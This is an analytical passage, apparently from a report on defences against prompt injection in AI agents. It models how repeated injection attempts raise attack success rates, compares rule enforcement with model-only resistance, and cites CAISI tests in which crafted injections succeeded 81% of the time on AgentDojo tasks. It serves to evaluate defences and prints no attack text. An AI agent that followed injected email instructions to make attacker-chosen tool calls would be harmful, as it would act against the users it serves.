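A benchmark usually gives the attacker one attempt per case, but an attacker in a real deployment can send a hundred emails. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1%, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success.

Under a fixed policy, repeated attempts at the same attack are not independent, because a call that the policy blocks will be blocked every time. If the policy permits the call, only the model can stop the attack, and with enough attempts it will probably make the call. Repeated attacks therefore never succeed in some cases and almost always succeed eventually in the rest.

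Let s be the share of cases in which the policy leaves the attacker a route, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds in one of those cases. ASR after n attempts is then s × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ). All four invented defences below have an ASR of 1% on a benchmark with one attempt per case:

| Cases with a route (s) | Chance per attempt in those cases (q) | ASR, 1 attempt | ASR, 10 attempts | ASR, 100 attempts |
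|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |

The last row describes an agent whose only protection is a model that is equally resistant in every case. Rule enforcement has an advantage over a filter because it keeps s below 100%, but a single-attempt ASR isn't enough to tell which row a framework belongs in.

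The advantage is smaller when a language model writes the policies. The model may write two different policies for the same request, only one of which leaves the attacker a route. An injected email can also stay in an inbox while its owner makes a hundred different requests, each with its own policy. If each policy independently has a 1% chance of leaving the attacker a route, the chance that at least one does is again 63%.

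CAISI repeated attacks on an agent without rule enforcement. Across five attack goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. As in the Claude Opus 4.5 tests, the rate rose much more slowly than it would if attempts were independent. The goals varied widely in success rate and potential harm, so CAISI recommends reporting results for each goal as well as the average.

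Persistent attackers also improve their text. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new injections on some of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks and tested them on others. They succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new injections also worked well in the other three suites, so an attacker doesn't need to know the exact environment. These results are for one model from 2024, and a fixed policy would limit how far better wording could raise the success rate.

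Repeating an attack carries a risk for the attacker that benchmarks leave out. Each blocked call leaves a record, and a company that reads its records might notice the tenth attempt and remove the source.

### Missing field data

Every security case in a benchmark contains an attack, while most real requests probably don't. Suppose one request in 10,000 exposes the agent to an injection and ASR is 1%. A million requests would then lead to one successful attack. If the framework also lowered benign utility by five points, there would be 50,000 extra failed tasks. With one injection in 100 requests, there would be 100 successful attacks and still 50,000 extra failed tasks. A company needs to know the rate of attacks to decide whether the protection is worth the extra failed tasks, and it can't get that rate from a benchmark.

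None of the papers on these frameworks or the independent tests described so far gives attack or blocking rates from real use. Their results all come from simulated environments. A company that runs such a framework could count blocked calls and have people check a sample to see how many were attacks and how many legitimate. Successful attacks would be harder to count, because their calls look like any other permitted call.
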